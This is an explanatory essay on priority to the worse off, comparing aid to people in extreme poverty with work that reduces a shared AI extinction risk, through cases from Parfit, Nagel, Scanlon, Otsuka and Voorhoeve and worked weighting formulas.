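# Priority to the worse off: aid to people in extreme poverty or reducing an AI risk that everyone shares

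## What does it mean to give priority to the worse off, and what is being compared?

Priority to the worse off is the idea in moral philosophy that helping a person matters more when that person is badly off. Philosophers developed it mainly for questions about sharing scarce things such as medical care or income, but it also bears on the choice between good causes. A donor or a government can help people in extreme poverty, meaning people who live below the World Bank's international poverty line, for instance by buying mosquito nets for places where malaria kills children. The same money could instead pay for work that slightly lowers universal AI risk, the chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone, or nearly everyone, now alive. The nets greatly benefit some of the poorest people in the world, while the AI work gives a very small benefit to each of about eight billion people, rich and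 poor.

*If contractualism, then AMF*, a paper by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets up nearly the same choice. It compares a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that supplies bed nets, with a gift that reduces the probability of human extinction by a tiny amount, from an asteroid strike, for example. Replacing the asteroid with AI changes little in the structure. In both versions, poor people could benefit from either gift, since the catastrophe would kill them too. The donor is therefore not choosing between poor people and rich people, and it is not obvious at the outset that a special concern for the badly off settles the choice.

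Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, which many people who work on such risks consider the largest part of what is at stake. But including future generations from the start would obscure the question about priority, because there could be so many of them that the answer would depend almost entirely on whether it is good to bring people into existence. On a view based on individual claims, they may make little difference anyway because, as Rethink Priorities argues, any particular possible person has only a minute chance of ever existing, and so only a minute claim. The comparison is clearer among people alive today, who already have lives that can go better or worse.

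### The two-child case

In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The parent is changing jobs and can move the family to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a semi-rural suburb, where the first child, who loves sports and nature, would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the suburb would benefit the first child substantially more than the city would benefit the second, who would be less miserable with treatment but still not happy. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve call the children Ann and Ben and supply figures, to which the table adds the total and the gap between the children.

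| | Ann | Ben | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 99 | 21 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 100 | 40 |

The figures stand for lifetime well-being, which is how good a person's whole life is for that person. A life at 0 is no better for the person than never having lived, and a life at 100 is unusually good.

Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one with the greatest total well-being, whoever gets it, so they would choose the suburb, where the total is 100 rather than 99. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, even though the help would achieve less, but he added that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

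There are two different ways to explain why the city might be better. An egalitarian thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The city cuts the gap from 40 to 21 and lowers total well-being by only one unit, which seems worthwhile. But suppose the family lives in the suburb and Ann, from natural causes, develops the same disability as Ben and drops to 30. Ann has lost a great deal and Ben has gained nothing, yet the egalitarian has to say that things are in one way better than before, because the gap has vanished. This is the levelling-down objection. Parfit, who gave it that name, thought in *Equality and Priority* (1997) that it had great force but was not decisive. Otsuka and Voorhoeve are not persuaded by it, because they think Ann's misfortune removes an unfairness and is in that respect an improvement, however bad the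 change is overall.

The other explanation does not appeal to equality. On what Parfit called the Priority View, which philosophers now usually call prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The priority depends on the recipient's absolute level. Parfit compared this to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it hard to breathe even if nobody were standing lower down. Similarly, Ben's nine units matter more because he starts from 30, and they would matter just as much if Ann had never been born. A prioritarian can say that levelling down is in no way good, because Ann's fall to 30 is only a loss for her.

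Ann stands to gain 10 units and Ben 9, so the city is the better choice if Ben's units get only slightly more weight, above about 1.11 times Ann's. Parfit's own figures for the same family require much more, and are closer to what Nagel described. The healthy child gets 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, while the other child gets 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb, so a unit for the second child must count more than five times as much for the city to be better. Two prioritarians could therefore agree about Ann and Ben but disagree about Parfit's version. Priority in this sense means extra weight, not absolute precedence. Parfit was explicit that a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a benefit to the worse off, and that there may be no precise answer about how large.

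The Priority View also applies to people with no connection to one another, which matters when the people in need live far from the people with money. Parfit imagined a world in which two halves of humanity do not know of each other, one half at level 100 and the other at 200, and compared it with a world where everyone is at 145. Many people think the second world is better, although its average is lower (145 against 150). Some egalitarians cannot agree, because they think inequality is objectionable only when someone has acted unjustly or when people belong to a common scheme of cooperation. A prioritarian can hold that the second world is better if the 45 units that each person in the worse-off half gains count for more than the 55 that each person in the other half loses.

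Egalitarians still defend their view. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, O'Brien (2026) discusses a recent case that prioritarians seem able to explain and egalitarians seem unable to. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that the Priority View overlooks the difference between a conflict among several people and a gamble that affects only one person.

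### Two reasons to help the poor

Most people who think that money should go to the poor have two reasons, which they often don't separate. The first is that a dollar does more for a poor person. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. In Nagel's version, a further increment of many goods is worth less to someone who already has a lot. A utilitarian can accept this reason. The second reason, and the only one that gives priority to the worse off, is that an equal gain in well-being may matter more morally when it goes to someone badly off.

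Parfit defined units of well-being so that each one is an equal benefit to the person. A rise from 99 to 100 benefits someone as much as a rise from 9 to 10. The units therefore already account for the fact that money goes further among the poor, which keeps that fact separate from priority for the worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that $1,000 adds 2 units to the lifetime well-being of someone in extreme poverty and 0.02 units to that of someone comfortable. A utilitarian then values giving the money to the poor person 100 times as much as giving it to the comfortable one. A prioritarian who counts each unit for the poor person three times as heavily values it 300 times as much. Priority contributes only the factor of three, so anyone who feels sure that the $1,000 should go to the poor may mostly be responding to the larger benefit.

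The two-child case removes the first reason for favouring the worse off, which is that help does more for them. Ben, the worse-off child, is hard to help, and the family's one move does more for Ann. Parfit observed that utilitarians favour the badly off when, and because, they can help them more. On the Priority View, the badly off have a stronger claim to help even when it achieves less.

Some sceptics doubt that the second reason is distinct. They hold that if a benefit does more to make the outcome better when it goes to a badly off person, it must have been a bigger benefit. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replied that this argument would also defeat egalitarianism, since egalitarians too say that a smaller benefit can do more good when it goes to someone worse off. His reply shows how much the argument would rule out, but not that it is wrong, and Parfit went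 on to assume the distinction without fully defending it.

To compare nets with AI work, one first has to estimate how much well-being each option can be expected to produce, and for whom, and only then ask whether the benefits to some people deserve extra weight. The AI work would give rich and poor people alike a slightly better chance of staying alive, not give money to the rich. Someone who favours the nets because they are cheap, and then adds a bonus for poverty because money goes further among the poor, has counted the same fact twice.

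### Claims, and whether they add up

Some philosophers prefer to talk about claims. A person has a claim to help if and only if they would fare better with it than without it. When a choice would make someone lose something, writers often call that person's claim against it a complaint. Claims compete when they can't all be satisfied. On the usual account, a claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they would be without the gain, so the account already includes a kind of priority for the worse off. It is harder to say how probability should affect claims.

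To aggregate is to add up benefits or claims across people. Utilitarians add them without weighting, while prioritarians first give more weight to those of the worse off. Under either method, the total grows with the number of people who benefit. If Ann has a twin with the same prospects, the suburb's gain becomes 20 units against Ben's 9, so Ben's units must count more than 2.2 times as much for the city to be the better choice. With ten healthy siblings, they must count over eleven times as much. Nagel thought that adding a third, healthy child would not change the urgency of helping the second, because he compared the children one pair at a time. But he could not believe that numbers never count. He doubted that the worse off must always come first if the choice lay between severe hardship for some very poor people and less severe but still substantial hardship for many more who were struggling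 to get by.

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up different people's complaints. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes the example from Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones is working in a television station's transmitter room when electrical equipment falls on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means cutting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will not be over for an hour. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait.

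Suppose Jones loses one unit of well-being by waiting for rescue, and each viewer loses a millionth of a unit if the broadcast is interrupted. Once more than a million people are watching, a utilitarian must leave Jones waiting. Scanlon would rescue him at once, however large the audience, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament and perhaps not entirely serious, doubted that the example matches what most people believe. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still defends the idea of justifying conduct to each person, though he now sees serious problems in his own formulation of it.

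Never adding up different people's complaints can also lead to implausible conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Contractualism* describes a choice, based on Parfit's work, between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. If complaints are compared one by one, the single person has the strongest, because they would suffer one day longer than anyone else. It is hard to believe that sparing one person that extra day justifies the agony of a million.

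Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep Scanlon's verdict about Jones without accepting that one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two judgements that he thinks many people share: it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, and right to save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His rule, as *On Limited Aggregation* restates it, is that a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Claims that pass this test add up according to their strength, and the rest drop out. The viewers' claims therefore drop out, while those of people facing life in bed still count. Much depends on where the cut-off falls, and the two judgements only show that it lies between a very minor harm and being permanently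 bedridden.

### Before and after the outcome is known

In the transmitter room, everyone knows who will suffer what. With malaria or AI nobody knows, so we can judge either ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by how people would actually fare in the possible outcomes.

Driving shows why many philosophers prefer to judge ex ante. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob benefits all his life from living in a city with cars until a blameless driver kills him. Ex post, Bob's complaint against permitting cars outweighs the inconvenience that a ban would cause anyone else. Since people die this way in every large city, a contractualist who judged only ex post would have to ban driving. Ex ante, Bob faced a very small risk in return for large and nearly certain benefits, so it would have been unreasonable for him to object. Scanlon favoured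 ex post judgement in 1998 but later moved away from it, as most contractualists have.

A different case supports comparing complaints ex post instead. A hundred people are working in a field with one unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. If Z does nothing, the mine will certainly give one of the workers an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Ex ante, each worker faces a 1 per cent chance of that injury, equivalent to a tenth of a case of pneumonia, so Z's complaint is ten times stronger than any worker's. Ex post, some worker has a complaint ten times stronger than Z's. Most people think that Z should disarm the mine.

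The same split exists within priority itself. In one of Parfit's cases, one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at level 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse off. A helper can raise either the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Ex ante, the second act is better for both men, since it gives each an expected level of 50.5 rather than 50. Parfit would still choose the first. He reasoned that one of them really is at level 10, and that it makes no moral difference that the helper doesn't know which.

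The ex ante and ex post standpoints give very different results for an AI risk that everyone shares. Suppose a grant lowers that risk by one in a million. Ex ante, each person alive has a claim to a one-in-a-million better chance of survival, which looks more like a viewer's claim than like Jones's. A mosquito net also only improves a child's chance of survival, but by much more. Ex post, in the outcome where the grant prevents a catastrophe, every person alive has a life at stake.

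## Does priority depend on a person's own level or on competing claims?

Prioritarians and egalitarians can both say that the family with two children should move to the city for Ben's sake. The case can't show which of them has the better reason, because Ben is both badly off in absolute terms and worse off than Ann. In 2009 Otsuka and Voorhoeve separated these two facts by replacing the two children with a single child who might turn out like either Ann or Ben.

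### The one-child case

Cathy is in her early teens and healthy, but she has a 50 per cent chance of developing Ben's disability. Her parent has to choose between the city and the suburb before anyone knows whether she will develop it, and the family won't be able to move again. In their later chapter, Otsuka and Voorhoeve give Cathy the same figures as Ann and Ben.

| | Cathy healthy (50%) | Cathy disabled (50%) | Expected well-being |
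|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The last column gives expected well-being, which is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. It is half a unit higher for the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve define the units so that one prospect has higher expected well-being for Cathy exactly when a calm, rational and well-informed person who cared only about her interests would choose it for her. Such a person would therefore choose the suburb, and any caution that would be good for Cathy is already included in the numbers.

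Final-utility prioritarians weight the well-being in each possible outcome before taking the expectation. Suppose they count each unit between 30 and 39 one and a half times as heavily as a unit between 60 and 70. The city's advantage if Cathy is disabled is then worth 0.5 × 9 × 1.5 = 6.75, and the suburb's advantage if she is healthy is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so they choose the city. For Ann and Ben, the same weights give 13.5 for the city and 10 for the suburb. Both of Cathy's figures are half of these because of the 0.5 probabilities, so the choice is the same. With any weight above about 1.11, they choose the city for the two children for Ben's sake, and they also choose it for Cathy, against her own expected interest.

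Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is wrong for two reasons. One is that only Cathy's well-being is at stake. If her parent chooses the suburb and she becomes disabled, the parent can still truthfully tell her that they weighed her possible gains against her possible losses and did the best they could for her. A parent who chose the city would have to say that a gain in her worse future counted for more than it was worth to her. They think it is odd to decide what to do for someone on any basis other than that person's good.

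Their other reason concerns the difference between one life and two. The parent can offer Cathy a justification that nobody could offer Ben, because the suburb never had any prospect of making his life better. Rawls complained that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain. In doing so, they neglect the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's loss is not made good by another person's gain. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accuse final-utility prioritarians of the reverse mistake, which is to neglect the unity of a single person's life by treating that person's possible futures as if they were separate people with conflicting interests.

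### Is the judgement about Cathy right?

Not everyone agrees about cases like Cathy's. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, discusses the starker example that opens the 2009 article. A person will develop one of two impairments, with an equal chance of each. The very severe one would leave them unable to sit up for much of the time, and the slight one would only limit how far they can walk. They must choose between two treatments before knowing which impairment they will develop. The first would make the very severe impairment severe, and the second would cure the slight one. The person is indifferent between the treatments, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve thought that a stranger choosing for that person could reasonably be indifferent too. They thought the stranger should favour the treatment for the very severe impairment only when choosing for a group of people, half of whom would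 develop one impairment and half the other.

Porter finds nothing counterintuitive in favouring that treatment for the single person as well, since relieving worse symptoms matters more. Porter also points out that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cited survey evidence for their judgement about the group but none for their judgement about the individual. In their later chapter, Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite studies that compare the two kinds of choice and generally found that people give much more weight to the worst off when different people's interests conflict, though one critic disputes that reading. The studies are decent evidence that people treat the cases differently, but they don't show that people would give no extra weight to Cathy's worse future.

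Parfit disputed the inference that an act is wrong because it is worse for someone in expectation. It is very hard to believe that we ought to do what will actually be worse for everyone affected, but an act that is worse for someone in expectation may turn out better for them. His example is Dick, an unconscious patient who is equally likely to become severely or slightly disabled. The doctors can partly cure the severe condition or wholly cure the slight one, and the second would benefit him slightly more. Treating the severe condition is therefore worse for Dick in expectation, but it would turn out better for him if he has that condition, which is the outcome where he is badly off. Parfit thought that people deciding for someone else, without knowing what that person wants, should avoid some risks that the person could rationally choose to take. If Dick were awake and asked for the treatment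 for the slight condition, the doctors could give it to him out of respect for his autonomy.

The appeal to caution is weaker than it looks, at least against the case as Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe it. Cathy's expected well-being already takes into account any caution that serves her interests. Parfit must therefore claim that morality requires further caution even though it isn't good for her in expectation, and the two sides dispute exactly that claim.

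Parfit's better point was that someone who turns out very badly off is probably worse off than most other people, so an egalitarian also has a reason to help them in that outcome. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this. Their verdict about Cathy holds only if the parent sets aside everyone else's well-being, and they object more to the prioritarian's explanation than to what the prioritarian would do.

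Prioritarians can also appeal to autonomy. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, argue that prioritarians can value things besides weighted well-being. They can then favour Cathy's expected interest because doing so respects what she would choose for herself, a reason that can't settle a conflict between two children. Otsuka and Voorhoeve tried to block this reply by making the child too young to have reliable preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that the person deciding could then know how well each future would go for the child only if some things are good for people regardless of what they want or enjoy. They believe most prioritarians can therefore set the example aside.

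### Albert and Bob

A second argument doesn't need the verdict about Cathy. Crisp (2011), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, seemed to assume that the complaint about separate persons rests on that verdict, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011), in *Reply to Crisp*, insisted that it does not. Even if prioritarians are right to give some extra weight to the worse of one person's possible futures, a possible loss should still count for more when the gain that might balance it would go to somebody else.

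In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) use a pair of cases to isolate this claim. Albert and Bob are ten years old, don't know of each other, and both see poorly, which puts them at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is life with excellent sight. A stranger can intervene to keep both boys at 0.8. If the stranger does nothing, there is an even chance that one boy's sight becomes excellent and an even chance that Albert's gets worse. The boy who might gain is Albert in one version and Bob in the other. The table shows what happens without intervention if the loss is 0.1.

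| Version | Boy | Gain occurs (50%) | Loss occurs (50%) | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss both Albert's | Albert | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| | Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain Bob's, loss Albert's | Albert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| | Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When the possible gain and the possible loss are both Albert's, the stranger can tell him that they let him run the risk for his own sake. When the gain would be Bob's, the stranger can only tell Albert that they let him run the risk for Bob's sake, although Albert would end up worse off than Bob whatever happened. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that for some size of loss, doing nothing must be justifiable if Albert might also gain but wrong if only Bob might.

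A final-utility prioritarian can't agree. In both versions, one boy ends up at 1 and the other at 0.8 if the gain occurs, and one ends up at 0.7 and the other at 0.8 if the loss occurs. The boys only swap places between the versions, which doesn't change the sum of weighted well-being. Utilitarians can't agree either. More surprisingly, neither can egalitarians who care only about how unequal the outcomes are, because the gaps are also identical. All of them evaluate one outcome at a time, so they leave out what Albert would have had if things had gone the other way.

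Here too, a prioritarian can reject the premise. Porter accepts that the Priority View does not allow such a shift in weight, but denies that anyone has shown the shift to be appropriate. Prioritarians already use their weights to decide when one person's gain justifies another's loss, and they need not use different weights within a single life. This position is consistent, but it means telling Albert that it makes no difference whether the chance of better sight was ever his, which few people in his place would easily accept.

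### The Competing Claims View

Egalitarians can repair their view by caring about prospects as well as outcomes. When Albert might gain, the gap in expected well-being between the boys is 0.05, and Albert has a 50 per cent chance of ending up worse off than Bob. When Bob might gain, the gap is 0.15, and Albert is certain to end up worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour a view of this kind. But it works only if equal chances matter in themselves, and not just as a sign that nobody was biased. Some philosophers deny that they do.

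Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also sketch a solution that doesn't depend on this, the Competing Claims View. It keeps the usual account of claims, except that a person's claim is stronger if they could gain more or if they are worse off than the people whose interests conflict with theirs. On this view, inequality matters only when claims conflict, because it strengthens the worse-off person's claim, and it is not bad in itself. If Albert is worse off than Bob and nobody can do anything for Albert, then Albert has no claim, and making Bob worse off would not be an improvement in any respect.

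When Bob has nothing at stake, only Albert has a claim, which is naturally read as a claim to a gamble that is good enough for him. When Bob might gain, Albert's claim to protection competes with Bob's claim to a chance, and Albert's is stronger because he would be the worse off of the two. By the same reasoning, Cathy should go to the suburb, and Ann and Ben to the city. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey don't offer this as a complete moral theory. They leave open whether and how to add up many people's claims, and they think some other principle must decide cases where our choice determines who will exist.

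Parfit doubted that claims need such comparisons. People he called Claim Prioritarians say that the lower a person's absolute level, the stronger their claim to a benefit. Of two people, the one at the lower absolute level is also the worse off, so people who hold either view can say that the worse-off person has the stronger claim to an equal benefit.

He also offered a case where comparing people with one another doesn't seem to help. In one world, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for one minute, which adds up to slightly more agony in total. The first world seems clearly worse, but nobody in either world is worse off than anyone else there, so prioritarians can explain why it is worse and egalitarians can't. This is a problem for egalitarians, but less of one for the Competing Claims View, which is a way of choosing between people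 with conflicting interests. If a rescuer could spare only one of the two groups, each of the fifteen would have a far stronger claim than any one of the billion.

### Parfit's mixed view

Unlike Porter, Parfit was willing to accept much of the shift in weight, and tried to explain it in prioritarian terms. Suppose Jack is 40, unconscious, and ill. One treatment will let him live to 70, and another is a gamble with even chances that he lives to 90 or only to 60. A prioritarian's weights make the gamble only just the better choice. Now suppose Jill is ill too, and the doctors must treat both patients the same way. They can ensure that both live to 70, or take a gamble in which either Jill lives to 90 and Jack to 70, or Jill lives to 70 and Jack to 60.

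Parfit argued that the shift concerns, at most, what the doctors ought to do, not how good the outcomes are. If it concerned how good the outcomes are, giving Jack twenty extra years would do more good than saving him from losing ten, while giving Jill twenty extra years would do less good than saving Jack from that loss. Jack's twenty years would then be worth more than Jill's, which is absurd.

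He thought prioritarians can accept that much if they give priority to people with poor prospects as well as to people who end up badly off. To make the two cases comparable, he added Jill to the first one and let her live to 70 whatever happens.

| | Jack's life expectancy | Jill's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment | 70 | 70 |
| Gamble with Jack's gain and Jack's loss | 75 | 70 |
| Gamble with Jill's gain and Jack's loss | 65 | 80 |

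Both gambles give a combined expectancy of 145 years, but the one that might benefit Jill leaves Jack with a prospect of only 65 years. Prioritarians who care about prospects therefore have a weaker reason to take it. Since the gamble on Jack alone was only just worth taking, the one that might benefit Jill may not be worth taking.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider this mixed view more plausible than either of its parts. They respond to it with two more families, in which every child has a 50 per cent chance of Ben's disability and the city and suburb offer the same levels of well-being as before. In one family, exactly one of Frank and Gwyneth will be disabled, while in the other, Helen and Isaac will either both be disabled or both be healthy. Each of the four children has an expected well-being of 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city.

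Otsuka and Voorhoeve would move Frank and Gwyneth to the city, because whichever of them turns out disabled will have a claim that conflicts with the healthy one's. They see less reason to choose the city for Helen and Isaac, who will do well or badly together and so have no such conflict. Expected-utility prioritarians, who calculate each person's expected well-being before weighting it, choose the suburb for both families. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the mixed view fails because it makes the reason to choose the city equally strong for both families.

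Crisp had supported the Priority View with a case about orphans who don't yet know which of two impairments they will develop. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the case supports their own view. They agree that there is decisive reason not to give the orphans the treatment for the slight impairment. But they think this reason is weaker than it would be if the doctors already knew who would develop the severe one, because the doctors could at least tell each orphan that giving that treatment had served the orphan's own expected interest.

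Parfit replied by looking at such cases from one person's point of view. Tom faces the same gamble whether Ted loses when Tom wins, wins when Tom wins, or isn't affected at all. If Tom has a justified complaint when he ends up badly off and Ted ends up well off, why should he have none when there is no Ted? Defenders of the Competing Claims View have to answer that Tom's complaint can depend both on what happened to him and on whether somebody better off benefited at his expense. People who find the latter irrelevant will side with Parfit, and the examples probably can't change their minds.

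### Priority only when interests conflict

Another option is to give weight to absolute levels only when people's interests conflict. Williams (2012), in *The Priority View Bites the Dust?*, distinguishes prioritarianism about the goodness of outcomes from prioritarianism about how we ought to act, and denies that the difference between one-person and two-person conflicts refutes every version. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, calls the view Williams develops Restricted Prioritarianism. On this view, a person's claim in a conflict with others is stronger the more they stand to gain and the lower their absolute level. When only one person's interests are at stake, the weights don't apply, and it is reasonable to maximise that person's expected well-being.

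This gives the verdicts that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want about Cathy and about each pair of siblings, and they concede in a note to their chapter that it "holds promise". But how much a benefit to someone matters now depends on whether another person's interests conflict with theirs, and Parfit's mountain comparison was meant to exclude that kind of dependence.

Lange argues that the restricted view still misses something. An expectant parent will have either the twins Anne and Betty or the twins Chloe and Daisy, with equal probability. Anne and Chloe would each be at 0.5 because of an impairment. Moving to the coast would raise Anne to 0.7, and moving to the countryside would do the same for Chloe. Neither move can help Betty, who would be at 0.2, or Daisy, who would be at 1. Lange thinks the parent should choose the countryside, because Chloe would be worse off than Daisy even after the move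 that helps her, while Anne would be better off than Betty even without help. A restricted prioritarian has to be indifferent, because Anne and Chloe have the same level and the same possible gain.

The Competing Claims View in its original form has the same problem. Betty and Daisy have nothing at stake, so their interests conflict with nobody's and their levels don't count. Lange modifies the view, arguing that it can include such comparisons while a view based on absolute levels can't. Prioritarians may deny, as Lange expects some to, that the parent has any reason to prefer Chloe, so the example will mostly persuade people who already think comparisons matter.

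Otsuka describes a case in which only one of two possible people will ever exist. Prioritarians can explain why one outcome seems better, while egalitarians seem unable to. O'Brien argues that egalitarians can explain it too, if it matters that someone is worse off than a person who could have existed. That would remove one advantage of the Priority View, but it doesn't affect Cathy's case, because both of her possible futures are her own.

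### A poor person's income and a poor person's safety

Suppose a donor can either raise a poor person's lifetime well-being from 20 to 22 or protect a rich person from a danger that would lower theirs from 80 to 78. The two people's interests conflict, so both views give the poor person extra weight. Prioritarianism does so because 20 is a low level, and the Competing Claims View does so because 20 is much lower than 80. A large enough threat to the rich person could still outweigh the poor person's gain on either view.

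The views diverge when income and safety would both go to the same poor person. Suppose a woman in extreme poverty will have a lifetime well-being of 30 if she lives a normal span and 15 if an AI catastrophe kills her early. The chance of the catastrophe is 10 per cent. A donor thinking only of her can pay for income support, which adds one unit to her lifetime well-being if the catastrophe doesn't happen, or for safety work that halves the risk. The income support raises her expected well-being by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units, and the safety work raises it by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75.

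On the Competing Claims View, the woman is the only claimant, so the donor should choose the income. Restricted and expected-utility prioritarians would agree. Final-utility prioritarians would choose the safety work if they gave units between 15 and 30 more than 1.2 times the weight of the unit just above 30. On their view, priority to the worse off favours the safety work because the woman is worst off in the future where she dies early.

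## How do probability, size of benefit and prior well-being combine in one claim?

A donor choosing between income support and safety work for one woman has to combine three facts: how much each option could add to her lifetime well-being, how likely it is to do so, and how well off she would be otherwise. Different kinds of prioritarians chose differently for her because they gave extra weight to low well-being at different stages of the calculation, or gave it no extra weight when only one person was involved.

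### Three formulas

Let u₁ be a person's lifetime well-being if they get help, and u₀ if they don't. Either may depend on luck, so E(u₁) and E(u₀) are the expected levels. Prioritarians also need a function, g, that turns lifetime well-being into moral value. They usually talk about value rather than claims, but we can measure a person's claim well enough by how much help changes their well-being as weighted by g.

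| View | Strength of a claim in words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | Expected well-being with help, minus expected well-being without it | E(u₁) − E(u₀) |
| Final-utility prioritarianism | Weight the level in each outcome, then take the expectation, with and without help | E(g(u₁)) − E(g(u₀)) |
| Expected-utility prioritarianism | Take the expectation, then weight it, with and without help | g(E(u₁)) − g(E(u₀)) |

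Without weights, the order of the steps makes no difference because, as Fleurbaey notes in *Assessing risky social situations*, the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected value of the sum. The order matters only when g is a curve. The curve has to rise, because more well-being is always better, and flatten as it rises, to give priority to the worse off.

A convenient family of curves gives a small gain at level u a weight of 1 divided by u to the power gamma, the priority parameter. When gamma is 0, every unit has the same weight and g(u) is u. When gamma is 1, g(u) is the natural logarithm, ln u, and a small gain at level 30 counts 80/30, or about 2.7, times as much as the same gain at level 80. Any doubling then has the same value, so moving someone from 10 to 20 is worth as much as moving someone from 40 to 80. When gamma is 2, g(u) is −1/u and a small gain at level 30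 counts about 7.1 times as much as the same gain at level 80. For any gamma other than 1, g(u) is u^(1 − gamma) divided by 1 − gamma.

For a given gamma, these ratios depend on where the scale puts zero. If we added 20 points to everyone's level without changing anyone's life, 30 and 80 would become 50 and 100, and the ratio of the weights at gamma 1 would drop from 2.7 to 2. Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, points out that expected utility theory does not supply a meaningful zero by itself. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, set zero where we do here, at a life no better for the person than never having lived.

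### Amina and Ben

Amina lives in extreme poverty and has a lifetime well-being of 30. Ben is rich and has 80. Aid would certainly raise Amina to 33. AI safety work would cut everyone's risk of early death by 1 in 100,000. Such a death would leave Amina with 15 and Ben with 40.

Without priority to the worse off, Amina's claim to aid is worth 33 − 30 = 3 units. Ben's claim to safety is worth 40 units multiplied by 1/100,000, or 0.0004 units, so Amina's claim is 7,500 times as strong.

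A final-utility prioritarian might instead take g to be the logarithm. Amina's claim is then ln 33 − ln 30, or about 0.0953, and Ben's is (ln 80 − ln 40)/100,000, or about 0.00000693. The units have changed, so only the ratio between the claims is meaningful. Amina's claim is now about 13,750 times as strong as Ben's.

That ratio is the product of three numbers. Amina's benefit is 100,000 times as likely as Ben's but 3/40 the size, which gives a ratio of 7,500. Priority then multiplies this by about 1.83. The factor is smaller than the 2.7 above because Ben's possible loss would take him from 80 to 40, and units near 40 carry more weight than units near 80.

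Priority therefore changes the strength of Amina's claim by less than a factor of two, while probability changes it by a factor of 100,000. It would take a much larger cut in risk for priority to matter. Without it, the two claims tie when the AI work cuts Ben's risk by 7.5 percentage points, since 7.5 per cent of 40 is 3. With logarithmic weights, they tie at about 13.75 points. Suppose the cut is 10 points. Ben's claim is then worth 4 units to Amina's 3, so without priority his is the stronger, but with the logarithm hers is, by 0.0953 to 0.0693. Outside the range from 7.5 to 13.75 points, both methods give the same answer. (Risks this large would also make Amina less likely to live to enjoy the aid, which these sums ignore.)

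A different gamma moves the tie, but not by enough to matter for a risk cut of 1 in 100,000.

| Gamma | g(u) | Amina's claim to aid compared with Ben's to safety | Cut in risk at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | 7,500 times as strong | 7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2√u | about 10,200 times | 10.2 points |
| 1 | ln u | about 13,750 times | 13.75 points |
| 2 | −1/u | about 24,200 times | 24.2 points |

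Going from no priority to a gamma of 2 makes Amina's claim a little over three times stronger relative to Ben's. If the AI work cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, Ben's claim would become ten times stronger. Anyone unsure about both numbers would therefore learn more from a better estimate of the risk cut than from settling the value of gamma, at least when comparing one person with another. But at a very high gamma, such as 5, Amina's three units would outweigh saving Ben from certain death.

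Suppose the two people were swapped, so that the aid would certainly raise Ben from 80 to 83 and Amina had the competing claim to safety. Ben's claim would be 20,000 times as strong as Amina's without priority and still about 5,300 times as strong with the logarithm. Even someone who gives considerable priority to the poor would have to accept that Ben, who is rich, has by far the stronger individual claim, because his benefit is certain and hers is very unlikely.

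Amina also has her own claim to safety, worth 15/100,000 = 0.00015 units without priority. Her claim to aid is 20,000 times stronger without priority and about 13,750 times stronger with the logarithm. Final-utility priority therefore gives her claim to safety slightly more weight relative to her claim to aid, as it did for the woman choosing between income and safety, but not nearly enough to change the result.

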